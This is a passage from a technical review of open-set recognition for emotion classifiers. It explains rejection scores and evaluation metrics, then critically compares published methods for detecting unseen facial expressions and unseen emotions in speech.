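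Maximum logit and energy usually rank inputs similarly. The energy score is at least as large as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is about 1.9 for seven emotions. The scale of the logits differs between classifiers, so neither score has a natural threshold like Chow's 0.7, and developers have to choose one from examples.

### Distance, OpenMax and disagreement

A system can also measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Let $\phi(x)$ be its features, $\mu_k$ the average features of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre is

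$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(\phi(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_k)}$$

and the score is $-d(x)$. Without $\Sigma$, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. Including it gives less weight to features that vary a lot. If a feature for head angle has a standard deviation of 5 and one for the mouth corner has 0.5, a difference of 1 counts as 0.2 for the head and 2 for the mouth (assuming the two features vary independently).

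Unlike a threshold on the logits, a distance threshold limits how far the accepted region can extend into open space. However, the Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud around its centre. Zhu and colleagues describe the distance to the nearest training examples as a more flexible alternative that doesn't make this assumption.

OpenMax combines distances with logits. For each class, the developer measures how far correctly classified training examples lie from the class centre and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances. In its simplest form, this gives

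$$F_k(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda_k)^{\kappa_k}}$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $\kappa_k$ set the scale and shape. An $F_k$ near 1 means that the input is far away even compared with the outlying members of the class.

Developers use a Weibull distribution because of a result in extreme value theory. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent values converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, including the Weibull. A developer can therefore model the edge of a class without knowing how the rest of the class is distributed.

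OpenMax then moves part of each top-ranked class's logit to a new "unknown" class:

$$z'_k = z_k\,(1 - a_k F_k(d_k)), \qquad z'_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k z_k\,a_k F_k(d_k)$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance to the centre of class $k$, and the weight $a_k$ is largest for the top class and zero for low-ranked ones. If the logits are again (2, 0, 0, 0) and $a_k F_k$ is 0.9 for the top class, its logit falls to 0.2 and the unknown class gets 1.8. A softmax over all five classes then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.59 and the former top class 0.12, so the system rejects the input. If the input were close to the class centre and $a_k F_k$ were 0.1, the two probabilities would swap.

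A different approach is to ask several classifiers. A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout is cheaper, since it runs one network several times with a random selection of its units switched off. Rabanser describes scores that average the probabilities and take the largest:

$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x), \qquad s_{\text{ensemble}} = \max_k \bar{p}_k(x)$$

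The average can hide disagreement. If one network gives happiness 0.9 and sadness 0.1 while another gives the reverse, both averages are 0.5, the same as if each network had given 0.5. The variance across networks separates the two cases:

$$v_k(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_m(k \mid x) - \bar{p}_k(x)\right)^2$$

It is 0.32 in the first case and 0 in the second. But networks trained on the same seven emotions can make the same mistake, so a contemptuous face may produce very little disagreement among them.

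### What each measure hides

Suppose a classifier knows happiness and sadness, and contempt is unknown. It receives nine faces and gives each a top label and a familiarity score:

| Face | True emotion | Top label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Happiness | Happiness | 0.90 |
| B | Happiness | Happiness | 0.80 |
| C | Sadness | Sadness | 0.70 |
| D | Sadness | Happiness | 0.60 |
| E | Sadness | Sadness | 0.45 |
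| F | Contempt | Happiness | 0.65 |
| G | Contempt | Happiness | 0.50 |
| H | Contempt | Sadness | 0.40 |
| I | Contempt | Happiness | 0.20 |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one known and one unknown face in which the known face has the higher score. Here that is 17 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. It does not depend on whether the classifier labels the known faces with the right emotion. Face D accounts for three of the 17 pairs even though the classifier labels it happy when it is sad.

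To measure FPR at 95% TPR, the developer chooses a threshold that keeps 95% of the known inputs, as *MM++* (2026) describes. With only five known faces, all five must pass, so the threshold is 0.45. The unknown faces F and G also pass, so the FPR is 50%. The measure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known inputs. If face E had a score of 0.10, the FPR would jump to 100%, while the AUROC would fall only to 0.75. Some papers instead treat unknown inputs as the positives, which changes what the figure means.

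OSCR takes the labels into account. For each threshold $\theta$, van den Bergh and colleagues calculate the correct classification rate and the false positive rate:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs accepted and correctly labelled}}{\text{all known inputs}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs accepted}}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

At a threshold of 0.55, the CCR is 3/5 and the FPR is 1/4. Plotting CCR against FPR at every threshold gives a curve, and papers usually report the area under it. This area is like AUROC, except that a known face counts only if its label is right. Here it is 14/20, or 0.70. It can't exceed either the AUROC or the classifier's ordinary accuracy, which is 0.80. A low value could come from poor classification or poor rejection, so AUROC and accuracy are worth reporting alongside it.

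OS and OS\* measure a system's accuracy at one chosen threshold. OS\* is the average accuracy across the known classes, where rejecting a known input counts as an error. OS is the same average with "unknown" added as one more class. At a threshold of 0.55, the system correctly classifies both happy faces and one of three sad faces, and it correctly rejects three of four contemptuous faces, which belong to the unknown class. OS\* is therefore (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67, and OS is (1 + 0.33 + 0.75)/3 = 0.69.

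Selective risk can also include unknown inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts every accepted unknown as an error. At a threshold of 0.55, the system accepts five faces and gets two wrong, D and F, so the risk is 0.40.

The next table compares this system with two useless ones, which use the same scores but accept or reject everything:

| Measure | Threshold 0.55 | Accept everything | Reject everything |
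|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unknown inputs accepted (lower is better) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| CCR (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| OS\* (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| OS (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Selective risk (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0 by convention |
| Coverage | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 |

A system that rejects everything gets a perfect selective risk. The formula would divide zero by zero, and Li, Sha and colleagues set the result to 0 in that case. Such a system also accepts no unknown inputs, so it looks perfect on that measure too. Its coverage of zero reveals the problem, which is why risk should always come with coverage. (Li, Sha and colleagues calculate coverage from known inputs only, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the ones here.)

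Accepting every input gives the best OS\*, because OS\* ignores unknown inputs. OS includes them, but only as one class among several. A system that labeled seven known emotions perfectly but never rejected anything would still have an OS of 7/8, or 0.875. Some researchers therefore report the harmonic mean of OS\* and the share of unknown inputs rejected, which is zero for a system that accepts everything and for one that rejects everything.

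AUROC is the same in all three columns because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A high AUROC means that the scores rank known and unknown inputs well, but a clinic can't infer from it how many contemptuous faces the system will accept at the chosen threshold.

None of these measures records which label an accepted unknown input gets, although this can matter in use. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) compared scores by AUROC and by how they affected the overall picture of the plankton community. On one dataset, the two rankings of methods had a rank correlation of only 0.29. An emotion system could have the same problem if someone used it to count how many people looked happy. Labeling every accepted contemptuous face "happiness" would distort that count more than spreading those faces across seven labels.

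### How the general scores compare

No score is consistently best. *TriScore* (2026) reports results for four standard open-set splits of image datasets. The average AUROC was about 0.834 for softmax, 0.846 for both maximum logit and energy, and 0.849 for nearest-neighbour distance. Softmax was better than energy on one of the four splits. Softmax and energy both had an average FPR of about 51% at 95% TPR, despite energy's slightly higher average AUROC.

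The ranking can also reverse within one dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tested classifiers that learned bird species in successive batches. With five batches, maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.842 and softmax 0.793. With twenty batches, softmax was slightly ahead at 0.796, while maximum logit had dropped to 0.781 and energy to 0.734. In the plankton study, softmax had the best AUROC on all three datasets, at 0.88 to 0.92. Softmax does discard useful information, but keeping that information won't necessarily help.

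Unknown inputs that resemble known classes remain difficult for all of these methods. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 scores on a deliberately hard set of images, and every combination of score and classifier had an FPR at 95% TPR of at least 64.4%. Mahalanobis-type scores were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier. The classifier that did best on other datasets averaged 21.2% on them and 65.0% on this one. Li, Sha and colleagues likewise found that adding a specialised novelty score to softmax helped with inputs very different from the known classes but made little difference with similar ones.

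Some apparent failures come from the test data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 older datasets lowered the average FPR from 22.6% to 12.2%. Contempt may have a similar problem, since AffectNet's annotators agreed on that label only about two-thirds of the time. If a face labelled contempt looks neutral, a system that accepts it as neutral has arguably done nothing wrong, but the test counts it as a failure.

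Improving how a classifier is trained can help more than improving how its outputs are scored. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained classifiers with "known unknowns", inputs that belong to none of the known classes but are available during training. On small image datasets, this raised the area under the OSCR curve by up to 5.9 percentage points with the softmax score. On larger datasets where the known unknowns resembled the known classes, two of the three training methods often did worse than ordinary training. These methods make the features of unknown examples smaller to separate them from known ones, but they also shrank the features of similar known classes. In a test with handwritten characters, some of the known unknowns looked like a 1, and the rate at which the system accepted and correctly labelled that digit fell to between 58% and 89%, while the rate for most other digits stayed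 above 96%.

The third method, which adds an extra output class for the known unknowns, avoided this problem. It worked best with newer scores that use the size of the features, such as PostMax, which gained up to 8.3 points on the hardest split. For emotion recognition, the obvious known unknowns are AffectNet's "none" faces, which closely resemble the known classes. An extra class would therefore probably be safer than shrinking their features, although the "none" labels are unreliable.

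## Detecting unseen facial expressions

The simplest unknown input for an expression classifier is a picture with no face in it. Developers usually run a face detector first, but it sometimes passes pictures without faces, and the classifier then assigns them an emotion. In *Open-Set Recognition for Facial-Expression Recognition*, Uchida, Orihashi and colleagues tried to detect such pictures with a model trained only on labelled faces.

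Softmax scores have a particular weakness at this task. A face halfway between fear and anger may get a top probability of about 0.5. A photograph of a dog may get the same, and then any threshold that rejects the dog also rejects the face. Uchida and colleagues instead estimate, separately for each emotion, the probability that the picture matches that label:

$$m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h(x)^\top v_y}}, \qquad s_{\text{match}} = \max_y m(y \mid x)$$

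Here $h(x)$ is the picture's features after a few more layers, and $v_y$ is the weights learned for emotion $y$. During training, each face counts as a match for its own label and a non-match for every other label. The match probabilities don't have to add up to one, so the ambiguous face could get 0.6 for both fear and anger while the dog gets 0.1 for every emotion.

They tested the score on RAF-DB's faces against Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog photographs, and on AffectNet's faces against its "non-face" pictures, which include sculptures and paintings. They used two networks, the light MobileNetV3 and the more accurate EfficientNet. The table gives the AUROC for each combination:

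| Score | Dogs, MobileNetV3 | Dogs, EfficientNet | AffectNet, MobileNetV3 | AffectNet, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.806 | 0.848 | 0.516 | 0.801 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| OpenMax | 0.833 | 0.627 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Match score | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.638 | 0.802 |

The match score performs best in every column, but with EfficientNet it is barely better than softmax. On AffectNet, changing the network improved on the softmax result far more than changing the score did. The best result on dogs is modest, since an AUROC of 0.854 means that a random dog is rated more familiar than a random face about 15% of the time. Unseen expressions should be harder to detect than dogs, because they appear on faces like those in the training data.

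### Holding out one expression

*Learning Deep Hierarchical Features with Spatial Regularization for One-Class Facial Expression Recognition* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues) trains a model on a single expression and tests whether it can detect the other six. The motivating example is panic disorder. Psychologists may want to detect a patient's fearful expression during an attack, but attacks are short and unexpected, so there are almost no pictures of them to train on.

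One model learns to compress and reconstruct faces, to locate points such as the corners of the mouth, and to keep the features of the training faces close to a common centre. A face gets a high "alien" score if the reconstruction is poor or its features lie far from the centre. The mean AUROC was 0.714 on CFEE, a set of laboratory photographs, and only 0.582 on ExpW, which has faces from everyday settings. The model worked best when happiness was the training expression, but its AUROC still fell from 0.877 on CFEE to 0.649 on ExpW.

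Zhang and colleagues present their 2024 paper as the first on open-set expression recognition. Luo and colleagues had tested unseen expressions a year earlier, but their model did not also have to name the known ones. Zhang and colleagues hold out one of the seven basic expressions, train a classifier on the other six, and test it on all seven. They repeat this for each expression in RAF-DB and FERPlus and compare five methods, with these averages:

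| Method | AUROC, RAF-DB | AUROC, FERPlus | FPR at 95% TPR, RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.497 | 0.424 | 0.917 |
| EOW | 0.631 | 0.592 | 0.913 |
| DIAS | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.858 |
| PROSER | 0.749 | 0.739 | 0.811 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.547 |

Softmax scored below chance on FERPlus, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the expression it had never seen than about the six it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues' method did far better than the rest on both datasets. It had the best AUROC whichever single expression they held out, and it averaged 0.876 when they held out two or three together.

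### Training with stand-ins for unknown faces

EOW, DIAS and PROSER come from research on general image recognition. All three change the classifier's training to help prepare it for inputs outside its classes. EOW adds an "unknown" class to the softmax, based on the energy score.

*Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIAS, which trains the classifier on fake examples. Moon and colleagues first used fakes from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The classifier had little difficulty with these, so they treated them as moderately difficult and added a network called Copycat, which imitates the classifier's behaviour and produces both harder and easier fakes.

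PROSER uses two kinds of placeholder for the unknown classes. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, first add an extra output to a trained classifier with $K$ classes and continue training with the loss

$$L_1 = \ell\big(\hat f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\hat f(x)\setminus y,\; K+1\big)$$

The first term trains the classifier to give each example its correct label $y$. The second term removes the correct class from the outputs and trains the extra output, $K+1$, to score highest among the rest. For a happy face, happiness should therefore rank first, the extra output second and the other emotions below. A face with an unfamiliar expression should not score high for any known class, so the extra output should rank first.

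The other placeholder is artificial data. PROSER takes two training examples from different classes, mixes their features at a middle layer of the network, and trains the classifier to label the result as unknown:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{pre}}(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{pre}}(x_j), \qquad y_i \ne y_j$$

Here $\phi_{\text{pre}}$ is the part of the network before the middle layer, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing takes little compute because it needs no separate network to generate images. It also pushes the boundaries of the known classes inwards, which leaves more room between them for unknown inputs.

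Developers can also keep OpenMax and improve the features it uses, for example with an attention mechanism that emphasises the most informative regions of the face and a network that learns to reconstruct the image.

Zhang and colleagues argue that general open-set methods struggle with facial expressions because all the inputs are faces, which makes the classes similar. DIAS, a general method that trains on fake examples of unknown classes, had an AUROC of 0.850 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, but 0.714 on RAF-DB, a dataset of facial expressions. A fake example different enough to represent a new animal may be much too different to represent a new expression.

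### Using wrong labels as a signal

Zhang and colleagues' method makes use of the way an ordinary classifier scatters the faces of an unknown expression across all the known labels. These labels look like random mistakes, and researchers already had tools for finding random mistakes in training labels. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the known expressions, then use it to label every face in the test pool. These guesses are called pseudo-labels. Most known faces get the right one, and every unknown face gets a wrong one.
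2. Train two new networks from scratch on the test pool, with the pseudo-labels as the answers.
3. Penalise each network if its attention map, which marks the parts of the face that count towards each emotion, changes when the image is mirrored (apart from being mirrored itself).
4. Alternate between the networks. After training one, fit a statistical model to its losses to estimate which pseudo-labels are probably correct, and train the other on those faces. Reset the learning rate every 10 passes through the data, so that training goes through several different states of each network.
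5. Use the final loss on each face as the rejection score. A large loss means that the face is probably unknown.

The training loss in step 3 adds the mirror penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 5\,L_{\text{cons}}$$

If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the pseudo-label, the rejection score is

$$r(x) = -\log p(\hat{y}(x) \mid x)$$

Suppose a happy face has the pseudo-label "happiness" and a new network gives that label a probability of 0.95, so the loss is about 0.05. If a surprised face has the pseudo-label "sadness" and the network gives that label a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.3, and the system rejects the face.

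The new networks can learn what happy faces have in common because most happy faces have the same label. It should be harder to learn why one surprised face is labeled "sad" and another "angry". But the first classifier computed each pseudo-label from the picture, so a similar network could in principle learn to reproduce them all, including the wrong ones. The mirror penalty is meant to prevent this by making the networks use the whole face instead of details that happen to identify individual pictures.

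### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, with surprise as the unknown class in RAF-DB:

| Parts included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.517 |
| Attention consistency | 0.885 |
| Attention consistency and learning-rate resets | 0.912 |
| All, including selection between two networks | 0.918 |

They conclude that attention consistency, the mirror penalty, is the most effective part. However, the first row has exactly the same AUROC for surprise as the ordinary softmax baseline, so it is probably that baseline. If so, the jump from 0.517 to 0.885 combines the effects of retraining on the test pool, scoring by loss and adding the penalty. Separating these effects would require a version with retraining but no penalty. The second network adds only 0.006.

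Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scattering matters by giving all the surprised faces the pseudo-label "happiness". The AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.803. This supports their explanation, since a network can learn to treat surprised faces as a kind of happy face more easily than it can learn labels scattered at random across six emotions. PROSER's AUROC for surprise was 0.806, so without the scattering the method had no advantage over PROSER. But 0.803 is still far above the softmax baseline, so something besides the scattering also helps.

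The test pool probably helps the method, which, unlike the four comparison methods, trains on the unlabelled test faces, including the unknown ones. The pool also contains an unusually large share of unknown faces, because Zhang and colleagues add the held-out expression's training images to its test images. RAF-DB has 12,271 training and 3,068 test images, so averaged over the seven runs, a pool has about 2,190 unknown faces and 2,630 known ones, which makes about 45% of the faces unknown.

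The gap between 0.909 and 0.749 therefore doesn't show that the method would beat PROSER with the same information. A fair comparison would either give PROSER the unlabelled pool or train the new method on a pool separate from the test faces. It would also vary the share of unknown faces. AUROC doesn't depend on that share when the scores are fixed, but here the scores come from training on the pool, so the share could affect them. The method still reached 0.815 to 0.893 with three expressions held out, when unknown faces are usually the majority, so it can handle many of them. A clinic or a driver-monitoring company would also need to know how well it works with few, which is harder to answer.

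Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.93 as they varied the weight of the mirror penalty, the length of training and the size of the network. They used the best-performing weight and training length for their main results, which may have raised the figures slightly. This is a smaller concern, because even the lowest of these AUROCs is well above PROSER's average.

A system can't retrain for every new face, so they also tested an "online" version that trains the model once and then scores test faces as they arrive. The mean AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.883. Computing the loss for a new face still requires a pseudo-label, so the system in effect compares the first classifier's prediction with a later network's output.

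The online result shows that the system doesn't need to retrain for each face, but not that it can detect an emotion absent from its training pool. To test that, researchers could hold out both fear and disgust, put only the disgusted faces in the pool, and see whether the trained system rejects fear. If it did, the method would be useful for emotions nobody anticipated. Otherwise, the developer would have to collect a new pool and retrain whenever the mix of expressions changed.

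### How many rejections are right

An AUROC of 0.909 sounds close to solved, but the FPR of 0.547 means that a threshold that keeps 95% of known faces also accepts more than half of the unknown ones. Whether a rejection is likely to be right also depends on how common unknown expressions are. If $\pi$ is their share, the fraction of rejections that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-\pi)}{0.05\,(1-\pi) + 0.453\,\pi}$$

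For 1,000 faces, this gives:

| Share of unknown faces | Known faces rejected | Unknown faces rejected | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 92% |
| 10% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 45% | 28 | 204 | 12% |

If 100 of 1,000 faces were unknown, half of the system's rejections would be wrong, and it would still give an emotion label to 55 of the unknown faces. With the same mix, about 70% of PROSER's rejections and 84% of softmax's would be wrong. The calculation assumes that the error rates from Zhang and colleagues' pools would stay the same with fewer unknown faces, which nobody has shown.

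The method's design probably explains why its FPR is much less impressive than its AUROC. The first classifier labels about 90% of RAF-DB faces correctly, so about 10% of known faces enter the pool with a wrong pseudo-label, as the unknown faces do. If the method separated correctly labelled faces from everything else perfectly but could not distinguish mislabelled known faces from unknown ones, its AUROC would be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. To keep 95% of known faces, it would have to accept half of the mislabelled ones, and therefore half of the unknown ones. Its FPR would then be 0.50, close to the 0.547 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

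If this is right, the system would have mislabelled many of the known faces it rejects. Rejecting them is an error in open-set recognition, because their emotions are among the known classes. But it is useful as abstention, since in most settings no label is better than a wrong one. A developer who treats the rejected faces as evidence of new emotions could be misled, because half of them may be hard examples of known ones.

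### Compound expressions and contempt

Holding out basic expressions is a somewhat artificial test, since nobody would build an emotion classifier without happiness. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested two kinds of unknown expression that a classifier would meet in real use. They used compound expressions from RAF-DB and contempt images from AffectNet as unknowns, with each dataset's seven basic expressions as the known classes.

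| Method | AUROC, compound expressions | AUROC, contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.552 |
| EOW | 0.679 | 0.507 |
| DIAS | 0.674 | 0.551 |
| PROSER | 0.648 | 0.610 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.771 | 0.674 |

In the tables of Zhang and colleagues, softmax and EOW score higher on compound expressions than on held-out basic ones, although the text says every method does worse. Softmax rises from 0.497 to 0.665 and EOW from 0.631 to 0.679, while the three stronger methods fall. A model may split its probability between two known emotions when it sees a compound face, which lowers the top probability and makes softmax more useful than usual. Softmax would then be detecting uncertainty between known classes, which is a good reason to abstain but weak evidence of a new emotion.

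PROSER's result is more surprising. It trains on artificial unknowns that mix two known classes, so a mixture of happiness and surprise should help it detect happy surprise, yet it is the weakest of the five on compound expressions. This may be because averaging the features of a happy face and a surprised face doesn't produce the features of a face showing both at once.

Contempt is the most realistic test and has the worst results. The new method's lead over PROSER shrinks from 0.160 on RAF-DB to 0.064. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to AffectNet's noisy labels and the classifier's accuracy of only about 60%. Low accuracy would hurt a method that relies on pseudo-labels. By the same reasoning as before, about 40% of known faces would have wrong pseudo-labels, and even perfect separation of the rest would give an AUROC of only 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. The actual AUROC is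 well below that, so contempt is probably difficult for other reasons too, such as its resemblance to neutral.

### Better classifiers and better rejection

Zhang and colleagues' explanation draws on a finding that classifiers that are good at recognizing known classes are generally good at rejecting unknown ones. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained three methods on standard image benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for unknown ones. They then tested many kinds of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 known classes, and chose the unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. The correlation was 0.88 for similar unknowns and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

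They used this finding to improve the simplest approach. They raised accuracy on the known classes with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and softer target labels, and they replaced the softmax score with the maximum logit. This system beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the best specialised method the same training improvements, its advantage was negligible. Some of the apparent progress in open-set recognition had therefore come from comparing new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

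Vaze and colleagues suggest that better classifiers have better-calibrated probabilities, which makes low confidence a more reliable sign that an input is unknown. This requires unknown inputs to produce low confidence, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments they often don't. Softmax was no better at detecting unknown expressions on RAF-DB than on AffectNet, even though the classifier was much more accurate on RAF-DB. The two datasets also differ in their unknown expressions, so this is not a clean test, but a more accurate expression classifier is clearly not always better at rejecting unknown expressions.

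Comparisons within one dataset look more favourable. Zhang and colleagues' method generally did better with a larger network, and softmax did better on both of Uchida and colleagues' tests with the more accurate network. However, OpenMax did much worse on the dog photographs with that network, so not every score benefits.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not include Vaze and colleagues' improved baseline, a carefully trained classifier with a maximum-logit score. This baseline would take little compute and would not need the test pool. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.497 and 0.909 a developer could close just by training the original classifier better.

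### Faces from a new dataset

In all of these tests, the known and unknown faces come from the same dataset. A deployed system also has to deal with new cameras, lighting and people. Liu and colleagues moved the open-set task from photographs to video, and Zeng, Yang and colleagues, in *PromptEmo*, combined it with a change of dataset. They use RAF-DB, FERPlus, AffectNet and the laboratory-recorded Oulu-CASIA. Each dataset in turn is the target, and the other three provide labelled training faces for six expressions. The seventh expression appears only in the target.

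Zeng and colleagues included Zhang and colleagues' method in their comparison, along with a softmax baseline that also tries to align the features of the different datasets. Their own method, PromptEmo, adapts CLIP with written descriptions of expressions and uses unlabelled images from the target dataset. These are the mean AUROCs for detecting the unseen expression:

| Target dataset | Softmax with alignment | Zhang and colleagues' method | PromptEmo |
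|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.759 |
| FERPlus | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.707 |
| AffectNet | 0.440 | 0.567 | 0.675 |
| Oulu-CASIA | 0.490 | 0.518 | 0.689 |

Zhang and colleagues' method falls from 0.909 to 0.591 on RAF-DB. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the training data and test procedure differ, and the method was never designed for a change of dataset. Still, one would expect such a drop from a method that depends on mostly correct pseudo-labels. With RAF-DB as the target, the aligned baseline correctly labelled only 31% of faces with known expressions, and PromptEmo 60%. When a classifier mislabels known expressions that often, a wrong pseudo-label is no longer a sign of an unknown expression.

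PromptEmo handles the change better, but it is not reliable either. Its AUROC on Oulu-CASIA was 0.855 when the unseen expression was neutral and 0.524, barely better than guessing, when it was happiness. Testing only the neutral case would give a very misleading idea of how well the system rejects unseen expressions.

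## Detecting unseen emotions in speech

Changing the dataset made unseen facial expressions much harder to detect. Speech researchers routinely face such changes because their corpora, or collections of recordings, are small. EmoDB, a German corpus of acted speech, has only 535 clips, and the English corpus SAVEE has 480. Each corpus also has its own speakers, sentences, microphone, room and acting style.

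Differences between speakers, languages and corpora affect even ordinary classification. *End-to-end transfer learning for speaker-independent cross-language speech emotion recognition* (2023) describes poor results when a classifier is applied to a new language or corpus. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) separates three kinds of change: new speakers within a corpus, a move from acted to natural speech, and a move to another corpus. In all three, the emotions can stay the same while the recordings become unfamiliar. A system that rejects whatever sounds unfamiliar may therefore reject a happy voice because it was recorded with a different microphone.

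### How a corpus can pass for an emotion

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on an English corpus and tests it on English clips of known emotions and German clips of boredom. A score that detects German would separate the two groups perfectly, and the researcher could mistake it for a detector of boredom.

More generally, let $a$ be the share of known test clips that come from one particular corpus, and $b$ the share of unknown ones. If a score recognizes that corpus perfectly and carries no information about emotion, its AUROC (counting ties as half) is

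$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, so the AUROC is 1. If known and unknown clips came from the same mix of corpora, the AUROC would be 0.5. A fair test therefore takes both groups from the same corpora. A stricter test also includes known emotions from a new corpus and checks that the system still accepts them.

Most research on corpus shift leaves out unknown emotions. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) uses corpora that together cover eight emotions, but its cross-corpus tests include only the emotions the corpora share. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) tests classifiers on "out-of-domain" speech from EmoDB and IEMOCAP, again with only the four emotions from training. Such tests show how well a classifier handles new recordings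 but not whether it would reject a new emotion. Van Leeuwen and Truong had already proposed an open-set evaluation in *An open-set detection evaluation methodology applied to language and emotion recognition* (2007).

### An extra class for other emotions

In *Emotion Recognition Robust to Indoor Environmental Distortions and Non-targeted Emotions*, Gao, Salekin and colleagues (2021) wanted to detect anger in the voices of people caring for relatives with dementia, so that a home system could suggest relaxation exercises. The system has to work from across a room, over the noise of dishes or running water, and while the caregiver expresses emotions it does not track.

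They combined five corpora of acted English speech and made distorted copies of the clips. Some copies are quieter by up to 12 decibels and have household noise added, some have simulated room echo, and some have both. The target emotions are happiness, anger, neutral and sadness. Fear and disgust go into a fifth class for "confounding" emotions, which the system recognizes only to set them aside.

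To detect emotions it has no training data for, the system rejects any clip whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues used calm speech as the unseen emotion. They chose Mahalanobis distance because it had worked best in a test with photographs of objects and house numbers, though it was among the weakest scores in Uchida and colleagues' tests with faces.

The results are F1 scores, which combine how many clips of a class the system finds with how often its labels for that class are right:

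| Classifier | Without distance check | With distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Four target emotions | 65.86% | 76.66% |
| Four target emotions and the confounding class | 77.78% | 86.64% |

Training on real examples of fear and disgust clearly helped. The four-class system had to detect those emotions by distance alone, and Gao and colleagues conclude that many of the clips sounded too much like the target emotions. Developers who have recordings of other emotions should therefore train on them. Still, the five-class system put only 81.4% of fearful and disgusted clips in the confounding class and gave the rest a target label.

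*Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a class called "Other" became a catch-all for ambiguous utterances when the classifier trained on one label per clip. A clip in that class may therefore be a mixture of known emotions.

The evidence about calm speech is weaker. Gao and colleagues write that the calm clips come from the TESS corpus, but their overview of the five corpora lists calm only for RAVDESS. Either way, all the calm clips came from one corpus, while the known clips came from all five. If that corpus supplied a tenth of the known clips, a score that detected only the corpus would have an AUROC of 0.95. This is a worst case, because training included other emotions from the same corpus, which should make its sound more familiar. Checking how often the system rejected known emotions from that corpus would show whether it was detecting the corpus rather than calm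 speech.

The sample counts are also hard to reconcile with the scores. The test set held a fifth of the 48,759 clips, or about 9,750. Adding calm speech brought it to 9,995, so only about 240 clips, or 2.4%, would be calm. Mislabelling all of them should lower an F1 weighted by class size by about 3 points, but the reported score falls by 10, from 87.9% to 77.78%. Either a number is wrong or the scores use a different kind of average.

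The high scores may partly come from memorizing particular clips. Each clean clip of a target emotion has five distorted copies, and Gao and colleagues describe a random split of the whole collection. Unless they kept each clip and its copies on the same side of the split, almost every clean test clip had a copy in the training data. A classifier trained only on clean speech got an F1 of 73.84% on clean test clips, while the one trained on both clean and distorted speech got 93.2%. Training on distorted speech can improve recognition of new clips, but the copies could account for some of that gain.

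The clean-speech classifier fell to 17.51% on celebrity interviews from YouTube. Gao and colleagues take this as a reason to add distortions to the training data, but they don't report how the finished system performs on the interviews.

### Unseen emotions from the same corpus

In *Are you sure?*, Schrüfer, Milling and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison by testing known and unseen emotions from the same corpus, so differences between corpora can't explain the results. They trained classifiers on anger, happiness, neutral and sadness from EmoDB, CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast, a corpus of natural speech, then compared the classifiers' uncertainty on EmoDB's test clips of those emotions with their uncertainty on its clips of boredom, disgust and fear.

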